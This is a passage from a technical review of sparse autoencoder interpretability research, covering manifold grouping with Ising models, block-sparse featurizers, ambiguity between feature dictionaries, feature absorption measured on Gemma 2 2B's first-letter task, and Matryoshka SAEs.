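When a manifold's latents are scattered across the dictionary, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Similarity between decoder directions is a poor guide, because latents that capture the same manifold can be at right angles, and those at opposite ends of a tiled manifold can point in very different directions.

Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. For each sample they record only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and they fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

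p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other given the states of all the other latents. A positive coupling means they tend to fire together, a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, and zero means that knowing one does not help predict the other once the rest are known.

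The Ising model improves on counting how often two latents fire together. A latent that fires on nearly everything has a high count with every other latent, but in the Ising model its large h accounts for this, so its couplings can stay small. If two latents are correlated only because both depend on a third, the model couples each of them to the third but not to each other.

With 512 latents there are 130,816 couplings to estimate. An exact fit would require a sum over 2⁵¹² patterns, so Bhalla and colleagues use pseudo-likelihood, which means predicting each latent's state from those of all the others. A penalty removes couplings that the data don't support. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups the latents by the absolute size of their couplings. Bhalla and colleagues accept a group as a candidate manifold if a few dimensions account for most of the variation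 in its activations.

Using absolute values means that the method can find groups held together by exclusion as well as by joint firing. The signs then indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group and call the result the signed cohesion:

- In capture, the group has about e latents, and the cohesion is close to +1 because they all fire together.
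- In shattering, the group is much larger, and the cohesion is close to −1 because its latents take turns.
- In dilution, the group is also large, but positive and negative couplings roughly balance.

The centred circle is a problem here too. In the perfect solution with four latents, "right" and "left" never fire together, nor do "up" and "down". The other four pairs have positive couplings, so the cohesion is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, in a group twice the expected size. A strict threshold would classify this as dilution. A centred segment is worse because its two opposite latents have a cohesion of −1, the signature of shattering. Some of the dilution detected from these signs may therefore be compact groups with separate latents for positive and negative values.

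On the planted manifolds, the method worked well at intermediate k, between about 8 and 16, where the couplings formed clean blocks. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that manifold structure can be recovered even where the SAE doesn't capture it compactly. The blocks were weak at low k, which is a little surprising, since shattering should produce strong negative couplings and therefore clear groups.

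This is partly because different manifolds shared latents at low k. It may also be because exclusion is harder to detect than joint firing. In a million samples, two latents that each cover a different eighth of the same circle would fire together about 109 times by chance, but they never do. The "right" and "up" latents of a captured circle would fire together about 1,700 times by chance, but they do so about 20,800 times.

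The benchmark leaves out one difficulty the Ising model was supposed to overcome. Related concepts in real data tend to occur together, so their latents can look as if they belong to one manifold. In the benchmark, every set of four manifolds is equally likely to appear, so it has no related manifolds to confuse.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this case, though with simpler grouping methods. They planted 64 segments and 64 curved manifolds in 128 dimensions, four per sample, and measured how well an SAE's latents reconstructed each manifold's contribution:

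| Grouping after training | R², independent manifolds | R², correlated manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Partial correlation is the correlation between two latents after accounting for all the others, so it is the closest of these to an Ising coupling. It lost much less than ValuePCA when manifolds tended to occur together. This supports conditioning on the other latents, but even the best grouping left more than a third of the variance unexplained. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried Ising-style couplings on SAEs trained on vision models, without great success.

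### Building the groups into the autoencoder

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun write that SAEs fragment a manifold's geometry rather than lose it, and that regrouping the pieces takes extra computation. They propose fixing the groups before training instead.

A block-sparse featurizer divides its latents into small blocks. In its simplest form, it keeps the k blocks whose activation vectors are longest. All the latents in a selected block may fire, with positive or negative activations. A block of three latents can then represent a whole sphere while counting as only one of the k blocks, so cutting the sphere into pieces no longer makes the representation sparser.

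Fel and colleagues compared this design with a TopK SAE on 128 planted manifolds in 128 dimensions. As in Jerpelea and Ananthram's data, half were segments, half were curved, and four appeared in each sample. Their embedding dimensions add up to about 237, so unlike the 48 manifolds, they can't all be at right angles to each other. Three kinds of block-sparse featurizer reached an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97 per manifold. A solver that knew the true subspaces of the active manifolds reached 0.99, the best possible score.

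The SAE scored about 0.53, even though Fel and colleagues let it use its best e latents for each manifold. Limits on the sign of activations can't fully explain this score, because this SAE was a block-sparse featurizer with blocks of one latent and could use negative activations. One latent of this kind can represent a segment exactly. If the SAE recovered the segments well, its average on the curved manifolds must have been far below 0.53.

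Jerpelea and Ananthram found a smaller advantage on their version of the data. Their block-sparse featurizer scored 0.77, with or without correlations between manifolds. Fel and colleagues picked the best settings for each method from a sweep, which may explain some of the difference.

Blocks also had their own kind of splitting, in which some manifolds were divided between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the subspace. Which manifolds split varied between training runs, and each of the 128 fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. When Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed eight active blocks for four manifolds, every manifold split. So allowing too many active blocks splits manifolds even when the blocks are the right size, much as a large k did in the SAEs.

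### Dictionaries made of points

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design is based on an assumption about how a network encodes concepts. The SAEs discussed so far represent a concept as a direction. Other designs use the decoder's columns as points, or landmarks, and reconstruct each sample as a weighted average of a few of them, with weights that add up to 1.

This can work for one manifold, since landmarks placed along a circle trace its shape. Bhalla and colleagues prove a lemma that rules it out for sums of manifolds. Suppose two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, and let δ be the distance from the origin to the nearest point of the second. If the landmarks cover the set of all possible sums to within ε, then every landmark is at least δ − ε from the first manifold. With two circles of radius 1, each landmark represents a particular combination of positions on both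 circles and is about 1 from each circle.

Therefore, no selection of landmarks can isolate one circle. The number of landmarks needed also grows quickly. If ten are enough for one manifold, covering every combination of positions on four takes about 10,000, and there are 194,580 ways to choose four manifolds from 48. If the second manifold passes through the origin, as a centred segment or disk does, δ is zero and the lemma imposes no constraint.

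Fel and colleagues saw a similar failure in a mixture of factor analyzers, a model in which each sample comes from only one of several subspaces. Its weights also sum to 1, and it scored 0.38 on their planted manifolds. When they kept the learned subspaces but allowed several to be added together, the score rose to about 0.88.

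## When different sets of features explain the same data

Scores such as the MCC and restricted R² count only the experimenter's list of features as correct. But two different lists can generate the same activations. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so in that case nothing in its training data identifies which list the experimenter used, and it may be wrong to count the other list as a mistake.

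### Two colours and two shapes

An argument about this began in the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* in March 2024. Anders and colleagues modelled pictures that each have one colour and one shape, such as a green circle. Their smallest version has two colours and two shapes, giving four planted features and four possible combinations. Each combination appears in 25% of samples, and the feature strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1.

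A small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied compressed the four strengths into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. The network placed the two colours in opposite directions, and the two shapes in opposite directions at right angles to the colours. The SAE trained on the two-dimensional activations.

In one condition, the colour and the shape in a sample always had the same strength, so every activation lay on one of the two diagonals between the planted directions. In the other, the two strengths were independent, so the activations filled a square. Anders and colleagues varied the learning rate and the L1 penalty over two orders of magnitude and trained five SAEs at each setting.

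With equal strengths, most latents pointed between a colour and a shape. At one typical setting, only one of the five SAEs had any latent that matched a planted feature. With independent strengths, the SAEs learned the four combinations almost perfectly at nearly every setting. That surprised the team, because the combinations are less prominent in this data.

As with absorption, the L1 penalty explains the preference, because the penalty is lower for one diagonal latent than for two planted ones. With independent strengths, the penalty for the diagonal latents is √2 times the larger strength. The table gives the average penalties, assuming exact reconstruction and planted directions of length 1. Its last row shows a third condition, in which 75% of samples contained only one feature.

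| Samples | Mean L1, planted features | Mean L1, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Independent strengths, 75% with one feature | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The combinations save much more in the first condition, yet the SAEs learned them less neatly there. Till pointed out in the comments that those SAEs hadn't reached the lowest loss, so this difference probably comes from training. His remedy, a penalty on latents with similar directions, didn't help. The four diagonals form the same angles with one another as the four planted directions do, so a penalty on angles is the same for both sets.

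### Did the data contain the planted features?

A commenter objected that the SAEs had done nothing wrong. The commenter argued that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and nothing in the training data showed which pair the experimenters had chosen. The SAEs had found four directions that described all the data, which looked like a success.

The objection is right when the strengths are equal. The data then favour one pair of axes, the diagonals, because every point lies on them. Anders and colleagues had conceded in the post that the combinations were probably the more natural basis for this data.

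The objection is too strong when the strengths are independent. The sides of the square run parallel to the planted directions, and a point's position along one planted axis doesn't depend on its position along the other. Positions along the two diagonals do depend on each other, because a point near the end of one diagonal can only fall within a narrow range along the other. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for axes with independent coordinates, could in principle recover the planted axes from this square. So the activations contain some information about which features were planted, but the L1 penalty rewards something other than independence.

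In the third condition, most samples lie exactly on the planted axes, and the planted features also have the lower L1. The SAEs found these features more often than before, but still not reliably. This is the clearest mistake of the three, and a preference for sparsity can't explain it.

Anders agreed that a different basis could have generated the data, but still thought that learning the wrong one would be a problem in language models. If an SAE had latents only for "the" in three different contexts, he didn't know how anyone would recover a single feature for "the". He and his colleagues noted that their case is special because it has four features and four combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 20 features but 100 combinations, and they expected an SAE to learn the features rather than the combinations in that case.

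### A second description of the absorption data

The same objection applies to absorption. In the four-feature experiment, 25% of samples contained the parent, with direction p, and 5% also contained the child, with direction q, both at strength 1. Suppose another experimenter plants two features that never occur together. "Animal other than a dog" has direction p and occurs in 20% of samples, and "dog" has direction p + q and occurs in 5%.

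| Activation | Share of samples | First experimenter's features | Second experimenter's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | none | none |
| p | 0.20 | animal | other animal |
| p + q | 0.05 | animal and dog | dog |

The two data sets are identical. The second experimenter would give the absorbed SAE a perfect score and the tied SAE, which had recovered p and q, an MCC of 0.85 on this pair.

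The second description also suits SAEs better, because "dog" and "other animal" never overlap, while "dog" always overlaps with "animal". *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and never overlap, and gives this as part of the explanation for absorption.

Standard uniqueness conditions don't rule out different dictionaries that explain the same data. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reviews one such condition. If any 2m of a dictionary's directions are linearly independent, the dictionary has only one way to write a sample with m active latents. Both dictionaries here meet this condition, so each assigns unique activations to every sample, but the condition doesn't select one dictionary over the other.

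Agreement between training runs doesn't show which set of features is correct either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign. It reasonably treats identifiability as a prerequisite for recovering any true features. But the L1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary in every run, so the runs can all converge on it.

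Perhaps the simpler description should win. One measure of simplicity is the number of bits needed to record which features are present. A feature that appears with probability x costs, on average,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

If each feature has its own independent code, the costs per sample are

- planted features: H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 0.811 + 0.286 ≈ 1.098 bits
- absorbed features: H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 0.722 + 0.286 ≈ 1.008 bits

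The absorbed description is shorter, as it always is on this measure when the parent appears in at most half of the samples. But independent codes waste bits in both cases. A better code for the planted features records "dog" only when an animal is present, because otherwise the answer is always no. The cost is then

H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) ≈ 0.992 bits

A better code for the absorbed features records "other animal" only when no dog is present, and it also uses 0.992 bits. The lengths must be equal because both codes describe the same three outcomes with the same probabilities. Once the code accounts for the dependence between the features, simplicity is no longer a reason to prefer either description.

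### Strengths that vary independently

The tie depends on fixed strengths. Let the parent have strength m and the child strength n, and suppose that the child's latent carries an amount c of the parent's direction. A sample with both features is then

mp + nq = (m − cn)p + n(q + cp)

The parent's latent has to supply m − cn, which can't be negative. So c can't be larger than the smallest value of m/n in the data.

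| Strengths when both are present | Largest possible c | Output of the parent's latent at that c |
|---|---|---|
| Both always 1 | 1 | always 0 |
| Parent from 0.8 to 1.2, child always 1 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Both from 0.5 to 1.5, independently | 0.33 | 0 to 1.33 |
| Parent can be close to 0, child always 1 | 0 | equal to m |

With even a little independent variation, exact reconstruction requires the parent's latent to fire on nearly every sample that contains the child. Determining the child's direction requires much more variation. The L1 penalty pushes c towards its upper limit, which explains the partial absorption in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*.

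*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a general condition under which only one dictionary is possible. Suppose at most K features are active at once. The data are "rich" if every set of K features occurs together with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all the samples. For two features, this means the samples don't all lie on a finite number of lines. If the data are rich, no other well-behaved dictionary with the same number of latents and the same K can reproduce them exactly. A dictionary with fewer latents would need at least 2K of them active on some sample.

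This condition fails if feature strengths are fixed, because all samples with the same features are then a single point. It also fails if the strengths are equal, because those samples then lie on a line. A strict hierarchy violates the condition even if strengths vary, because some sets of features, such as a child without its parent, never occur.

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for hierarchies in which a child can be stronger than its parent. Using the same rewriting as above, they show that c can't be positive. It can still be negative, with the child's latent pointing partly away from the parent, so the child's direction isn't unique. But in every remaining version, each latent fires on exactly the same samples as its planted feature. If strengths vary this freely, a parent's latent that fails to fire on some samples where the parent is active misrepresents the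 data.

SynthSAEBench meets this requirement only in part, because its generator ties each child's strength to its parent's.

### Two axes or many landmarks

A circle also has more than one correct description. We can give a point's position with two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, or name the nearest of a set of landmarks around the circle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters, calls this a duality, in which discrete features and a continuous manifold can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same thing.

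The bit counts follow the same pattern as for the parent and child. Locating a point to within about 0.05 on a circle of radius 1 takes roughly 10 bits with separate codes for the two coordinates, and 8.4 bits with independent codes for about 126 landmarks. Both descriptions take about 7 bits if the code uses the fact that the coordinates lie on a circle, or that only one landmark is active.

If all angles are equally common, the commenter's objection to the colours and shapes fully applies here. The circle looks the same after any rotation, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair of axes over another. Letting the radius vary doesn't change this, because a disc also looks the same after any rotation.

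*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* explains why SAEs often learn different latents when researchers retrain them. If many sets of axes or tiles represent a manifold equally well, two runs can produce different latents without either being wrong. So comparing the latents from different runs doesn't show whether the runs found the planted features.

### Latents as classifiers

A practical reply is to judge latents as classifiers, as Chanin and colleagues do. The absorbed "animal" latent is a poor detector of animals, no matter which experimenter made the data. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives a more worrying example, a latent that seems to track deception by a model. If that latent failed to activate in some cases of deception, someone who relied on it would miss them.

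The reply shows that absorption makes an SAE less useful for detecting general concepts, but not that the SAE has described the data wrongly. The animal latent is still a perfect detector for "animals other than dogs". The SAE also hasn't lost any information, since an animal is present whenever either the animal latent or the dog latent fires. But a researcher who wants to detect animals has to know which latents to combine, and a parent feature with a hundred absorbed children would require 101 of them.

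There is some evidence that the planted features tend to be useful classifiers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed a method for choosing an SAE's L0 that finds the correct value in toy models. In language models, the method picks the value at which small sets of latents work best as classifiers.

### Description length as a criterion

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between SAEs by description length. They treat the SAE as a way to send activations to someone else, and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. With D latents, of which L0 are active, and B bits for the strength of each active latent, the cost of a sample is at most about

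L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Sparsity alone would favour an SAE of unlimited width, which discards all the structure in the data, as a commenter on *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* noted. Description length penalises the extra width through its log₂ D term.

For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active and 7 bits for each active latent's value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but by a smaller margin than they reported.

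They also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same error. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned nearly whole digits, and narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could belong to several digits, which seems a sensible way to divide up handwriting.

The criterion can also reject some of the combination latents that SAEs learn when they have more latents than they need. Suppose two features each appear in 20% of samples. An SAE can represent them with one latent each or with three latents: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together.

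| | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features (together in 4% of samples) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| Correlated features (together in 15%) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

L0 is lower with the three latents in both cases. Description length is shorter with them only when the combination is common, so minimising it excludes combinations that occur by chance.

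It is less helpful with hierarchies. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a nested description, which records "bird" only if "animal" is present, is always shorter than a description with separate latents for birds and other animals. But only their nested code uses the dependence between the features. In the example with dogs, the nested code takes 0.992 bits and the separate code takes 1.008, but the difference disappears when both use the dependence.

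When feature strengths vary independently, the planted features have a shorter description than the absorbed ones. Exact reconstruction then requires the parent's latent to fire alongside the child's even under absorption, so absorption no longer saves bits on which latents are active. The parent's latent also has to encode m − cn instead of m, and a difference between two independent quantities takes at least as many bits as either one alone.

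### The features that the network uses

A third reply is that the right features are the ones the network computes with. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* includes this in its working definition, under which changing a true feature should change the network's output in an understandable way. True features must also be in their most basic form, so a combination of two wouldn't count.

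*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the data compactly, from features of the model, which make the network's computation simple to describe. On this view, choosing features by description length finds the first kind, which may not match the second.

The post's example is again two colours and two shapes. If one of the four combinations is always present, latents for the combinations are sparser than latents for the colours and shapes. They also take fewer bits to describe when each latent is coded independently, 3.2 instead of 4. But if later layers use the colour and the shape separately, the model's features are the colours and shapes.

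The same test could decide between the two descriptions of animals and dogs. A later neuron that responds to all animals can read the activation along p, so it depends on one planted feature, "animal", but two absorbed ones, "other animal" and "dog". A neuron that responds only to animals other than dogs can read along p − q, so it depends on one absorbed feature, "other animal", but two planted ones, "animal" and "dog". If a network contained both neurons, the test wouldn't decide between the descriptions.

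For a continuous variable, *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a hypothetical curve in ten dimensions that an SAE divides among 500 latents. The network might use only 100 directions for the curve, spaced more widely than the SAE's along most of it but more closely where the task requires precision. Or it might not use the curve at all, if the curve is just a pattern in the data. The activations would look the same in each case.

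If this reply is right, most toy models can't show which features are correct, because no later computation uses their synthetic activations. The experiments on absorption, SynthSAEBench and the 48 manifolds all have this limit. They can test whether an SAE recovers the experimenter's description of the data, but the only reason to treat that description as correct is that the experimenter wrote the generator.

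The network that Anders and colleagues trained is an exception because it has an output layer. This layer reconstructs the strength of each colour and each shape separately by reading the activations along that feature's direction. By this standard, the colours and shapes are the correct features even in the equal-strength condition, where every activation lies on a diagonal. An SAE can't learn this from the activations alone and would also need information from the output layer's weights or from what the layer computes.

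## Which parent-and-child results hold in language models

Researchers can't plant features in a language model, so to test for absorption there they need a concept that the model clearly represents and that anyone can check. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses the first letter of a word.

### The first-letter task

"A is for Absorption" gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked for the first letter of a new word. Each word was a single token, and the model is good at this task. The paper also trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the word's position. The probe replaces the planted feature of a toy model. For the letter S, the probe's weight vector gives a direction for "starts with S", and its correct answers show which words' activations contain that information.

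They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, but these latents classified words worse than the probes did in all of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

One example comes from an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does.

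To test whether the model uses that part, Chanin and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder before switching it off, which is a kind of evidence most toy models can't provide.

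They turned the example into a rate with four steps:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. If the letter has split into several latents, such as one for "l" and one for "L", include each one that raises the F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Count a word as absorbed if switching off one other latent has a much larger effect than switching off any other, and that latent's cosine with the probe is above 0.025.
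4. Divide by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction, as well as partial absorption, where the parent's latent still fires weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents at the word has little effect.

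### How much absorption there is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and the rate varied a lot between letters.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports numbers for 36 SAEs trained on Gemma activations, five of which are in the table. It replaces the switching-off step with a simpler requirement, that another latent supply at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe's direction. It also uses a measure that needs no probe and counts the words on which a more specific latent for the letter fires but the general ones don't.

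| SAE | L0 | Absorbed, using the probe | Only a specific latent fires | Precision of the main letter latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 2% | 0.58 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 4% | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 3% | 0.56 |

The first two rows agree with the toy models, in which a wider SAE hedges less and absorbs more. The next two fit the argument about limits on active latents, since saving one latent matters less when 160 can be active. But raising the L0 doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the letter latents much less precise. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fires on at least half the words starting with each of about nine different letters.

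The ReLU SAEs match the toy model less well. In the toy model, an L1 penalty of any size favours absorption in a strict hierarchy, yet the absorption rate in these SAEs, averaged over letters, never exceeded 7.8%. One reason is that they had hardly any letter latents at an L0 below about 50. The best candidates fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent represented the letter on the rest. Partial absorption, in which the parent latent still fires weakly, may be another reason, because neither measure counts it. A TopK SAE would usually cut off that weak activation.

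The two measures agree closely across TopK SAEs, with a correlation of 0.975. This is useful because the second measure needs only labels and firings, so researchers could apply it at any layer.

A harder problem is that people chose the concept "starts with S", and the model may use a slightly different one. *A Geometric View* looked for the smallest latent that covers most of each letter's words. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. More than half covered nearly all of their letter's words but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens, and many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place. For example, the latents for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Letter latents also miss some words that aren't absorbed. Many of these are non-English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the model seems to encode their first letter only weakly. Counting only words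 that the probe gets right removes most of these cases.

### A toy model built to fit

The agreement between the toy model and Gemma is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Chanin and colleagues built the toy model after they had seen latents like 6510 fail to fire on some words. Their experiment does show that hierarchy and a pressure for sparsity are enough to cause absorption.

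Details that nobody built into the toy model are a better test of whether its results hold in language models. When the parent and child features are equally strong, the toy model's parent latent subtracts the child's direction in full, so the two latents' encoder directions have a cosine of −0.71. But in Gemma, *A Geometric View* found that the encoder directions of parent and child latents are nearly at right angles.

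The prediction may appear to fail because it assumes that the parent and child have equal strengths. If the probe gives the true direction for "starts with S", a cosine of 0.12 means that the rest of what latent 1085 adds is about eight times as strong as its S part. If the parent has strength m and the child strength n, an encoder direction of p − (m/n)q outputs m − (m/n)n = 0 when both are present. With n about eight times m, the parent's latent has to subtract only 0.12 of the child's direction, and the cosine between the encoders is about −0.12. The toy model therefore predicts nearly perpendicular encoders for a strong child. This estimate is based on a single word.

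Another difference is that the L1 toy model pushes the parent's encoder output to zero, whereas a TopK SAE only has to push it below the cut-off. In the TopK SAEs with 20 active latents, the parent's encoder output was still positive on 85% to 96% of tokens where only the child's latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The parent's latent still detected the letter, but stronger latents were selected instead. In the SAEs with 80 or more active latents, it was far below the cut-off, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900.

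Zhang and colleagues came closer to a real prediction. Their formula predicts when a shared parent direction replaces several children, and they tested it on SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. They took families of parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into kinds. The measure they had registered in advance depended mostly on family size, so they developed another on 50 families and applied it unchanged to new ones. The new measure compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children.

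On the new families, this gap followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Families with randomly swapped children didn't show the effect. This is good evidence for the ordering, but not for the exact threshold. It also concerns children merging into a parent, which is a different failure from the one seen with "short". Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations made words for the parent category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect.

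### Hierarchies other than spelling

Spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, since every word has exactly one first letter. It is less clear how often latents form parent-and-child pairs like "animal" and "dog". *A Geometric View* examined pairs of latents in which one fires almost only when the other does. It used a language model to write a rule for each latent, then tested on held-out tokens whether the narrower concept was a kind of the broader one.

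When the broader latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN were nested under a latent for news media. When the broader latent fired on over 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs passed, and 87% of the nested latents were under latents this broad. So language-model SAEs contain meaningful hierarchies, but most nested firing does not reflect them. This supports Cao's argument that a tree-shaped SAE needs more than a rule about which latents fire together.

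### Tied weights and the activation-peak loss

Tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption in a toy model with four planted features and four SAE latents. In *Broken Latents*, the same team trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found mixed latents. The paper gives no rates, so it is unknown whether tying helped a little or not at all.

The team thinks this happens because an SAE for a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features, so its latents hedge, which tying can't prevent. The team also proposed this explanation after the failure. The toy models with five latents for 20 features show that it could be right, but nobody has checked it on Gemma. One test would be to train wider tied SAEs and see whether the mixing shrinks.

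The extra loss that penalises weak activations also worked poorly on real SAEs. The team suggests that, besides overlapping peaks, the cause may be that too many features merged into one latent, or that the highest peak doesn't belong to the feature the latent should keep.

A reader of the post gave an example of how the loss could go wrong. In a study of latents that fire together in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, the reader found separate latents for days of the week and another that tracked whether the token began with a space. When "Monday" began with a space, both latents fired at about half the strength that the day's latent had alone. The loss penalizes any activation below 70% of a latent's maximum, so it would penalize the "Monday" latent for correctly firing on Monday.

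### Matryoshka SAEs on two language models

Training on nested prefixes has transferred much better to language models. Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents.

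In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original female-words latent fired only on forms of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size and L0 had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with the original's, as well as separate latents for the names. This case was hand-picked, but at most points in the network the Matryoshka SAE matched the small SAEs' latents better on average. The exceptions were the activations before the first block and the output of the first attention layer.

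The 0.98 shows that the Matryoshka SAE preserved the small SAE's latent, but not that this latent matches the model's true feature. Small SAEs hedge, and a Matryoshka SAE's short prefixes are themselves small SAEs, so the two latents could agree because both contain the same error. The weaker activations of Matryoshka latents did sometimes seem harder to interpret than those of ordinary latents, as did those of small SAEs.

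For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five fixed prefixes on 500 million tokens, and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40 the results were as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

For most purposes, a tenfold drop in absorption is worth losing two percentage points of explained variance. At higher L0 values, Gemma also predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the others. The Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train.

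Bussmann and colleagues then tested the SAEs on 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming code. The Matryoshka SAEs beat the BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and all the other designs at lower L0 values. On most measures, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores held steady or improved as the number of latents rose from 4,000 to 65,000, while the other designs' scores often fell.

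The planted trees left open the possibility that a very strong child might come before its parent in the order and absorb it anyway. The estimate for "short" suggests that strong children exist. But a feature's contribution to the error is its frequency times its squared strength, so "short", at eight times the strength of "starts with S", would come first only if words starting with S were less than about 70 times as common as "short". They are surely more common than that, so the parent should come first.

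Dalili and Mahdavi also found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B when they replaced single latents with small groups. On GPT-2, they found less absorption for families of concepts other than letters too, but reconstruction was worse. Much of the evidence on reducing absorption still comes from spelling tasks, including Cao's 2026 test of Tree SAE, which used first letters.

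### Patterns that SynthSAEBench reproduces

The claim that SynthSAEBench resembles a language model rests on five patterns that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it reproduces:

1. Matryoshka SAEs score well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching-pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
3. SAE latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
4. Raising the L0 increases recall and lowers precision.
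5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

All five results were known before the benchmark came out in 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work for each, and Chanin was the lead or only author of the work behind the second and fourth. Their conclusion that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models is too strong, because a benchmark designed by people who already know the results can reproduce them without being able to predict new ones.

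The first three patterns are more informative than the fourth and fifth. The fourth follows partly from arithmetic, and the fifth may reveal little about the data, since the two designs work the same way after training. Matryoshka SAEs also kept their lead in latent quality, and matching pursuit its lead in reconstruction, when the correlations, firing rates and tree depth changed, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't need a finely tuned configuration to get these results.

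An AI agent redesigned an SAE to score well on the benchmark. If the benchmark predicts performance on language models, that SAE should also do better on them, but Chanin had not confirmed that it does.

### Checking language-model metrics against planted features

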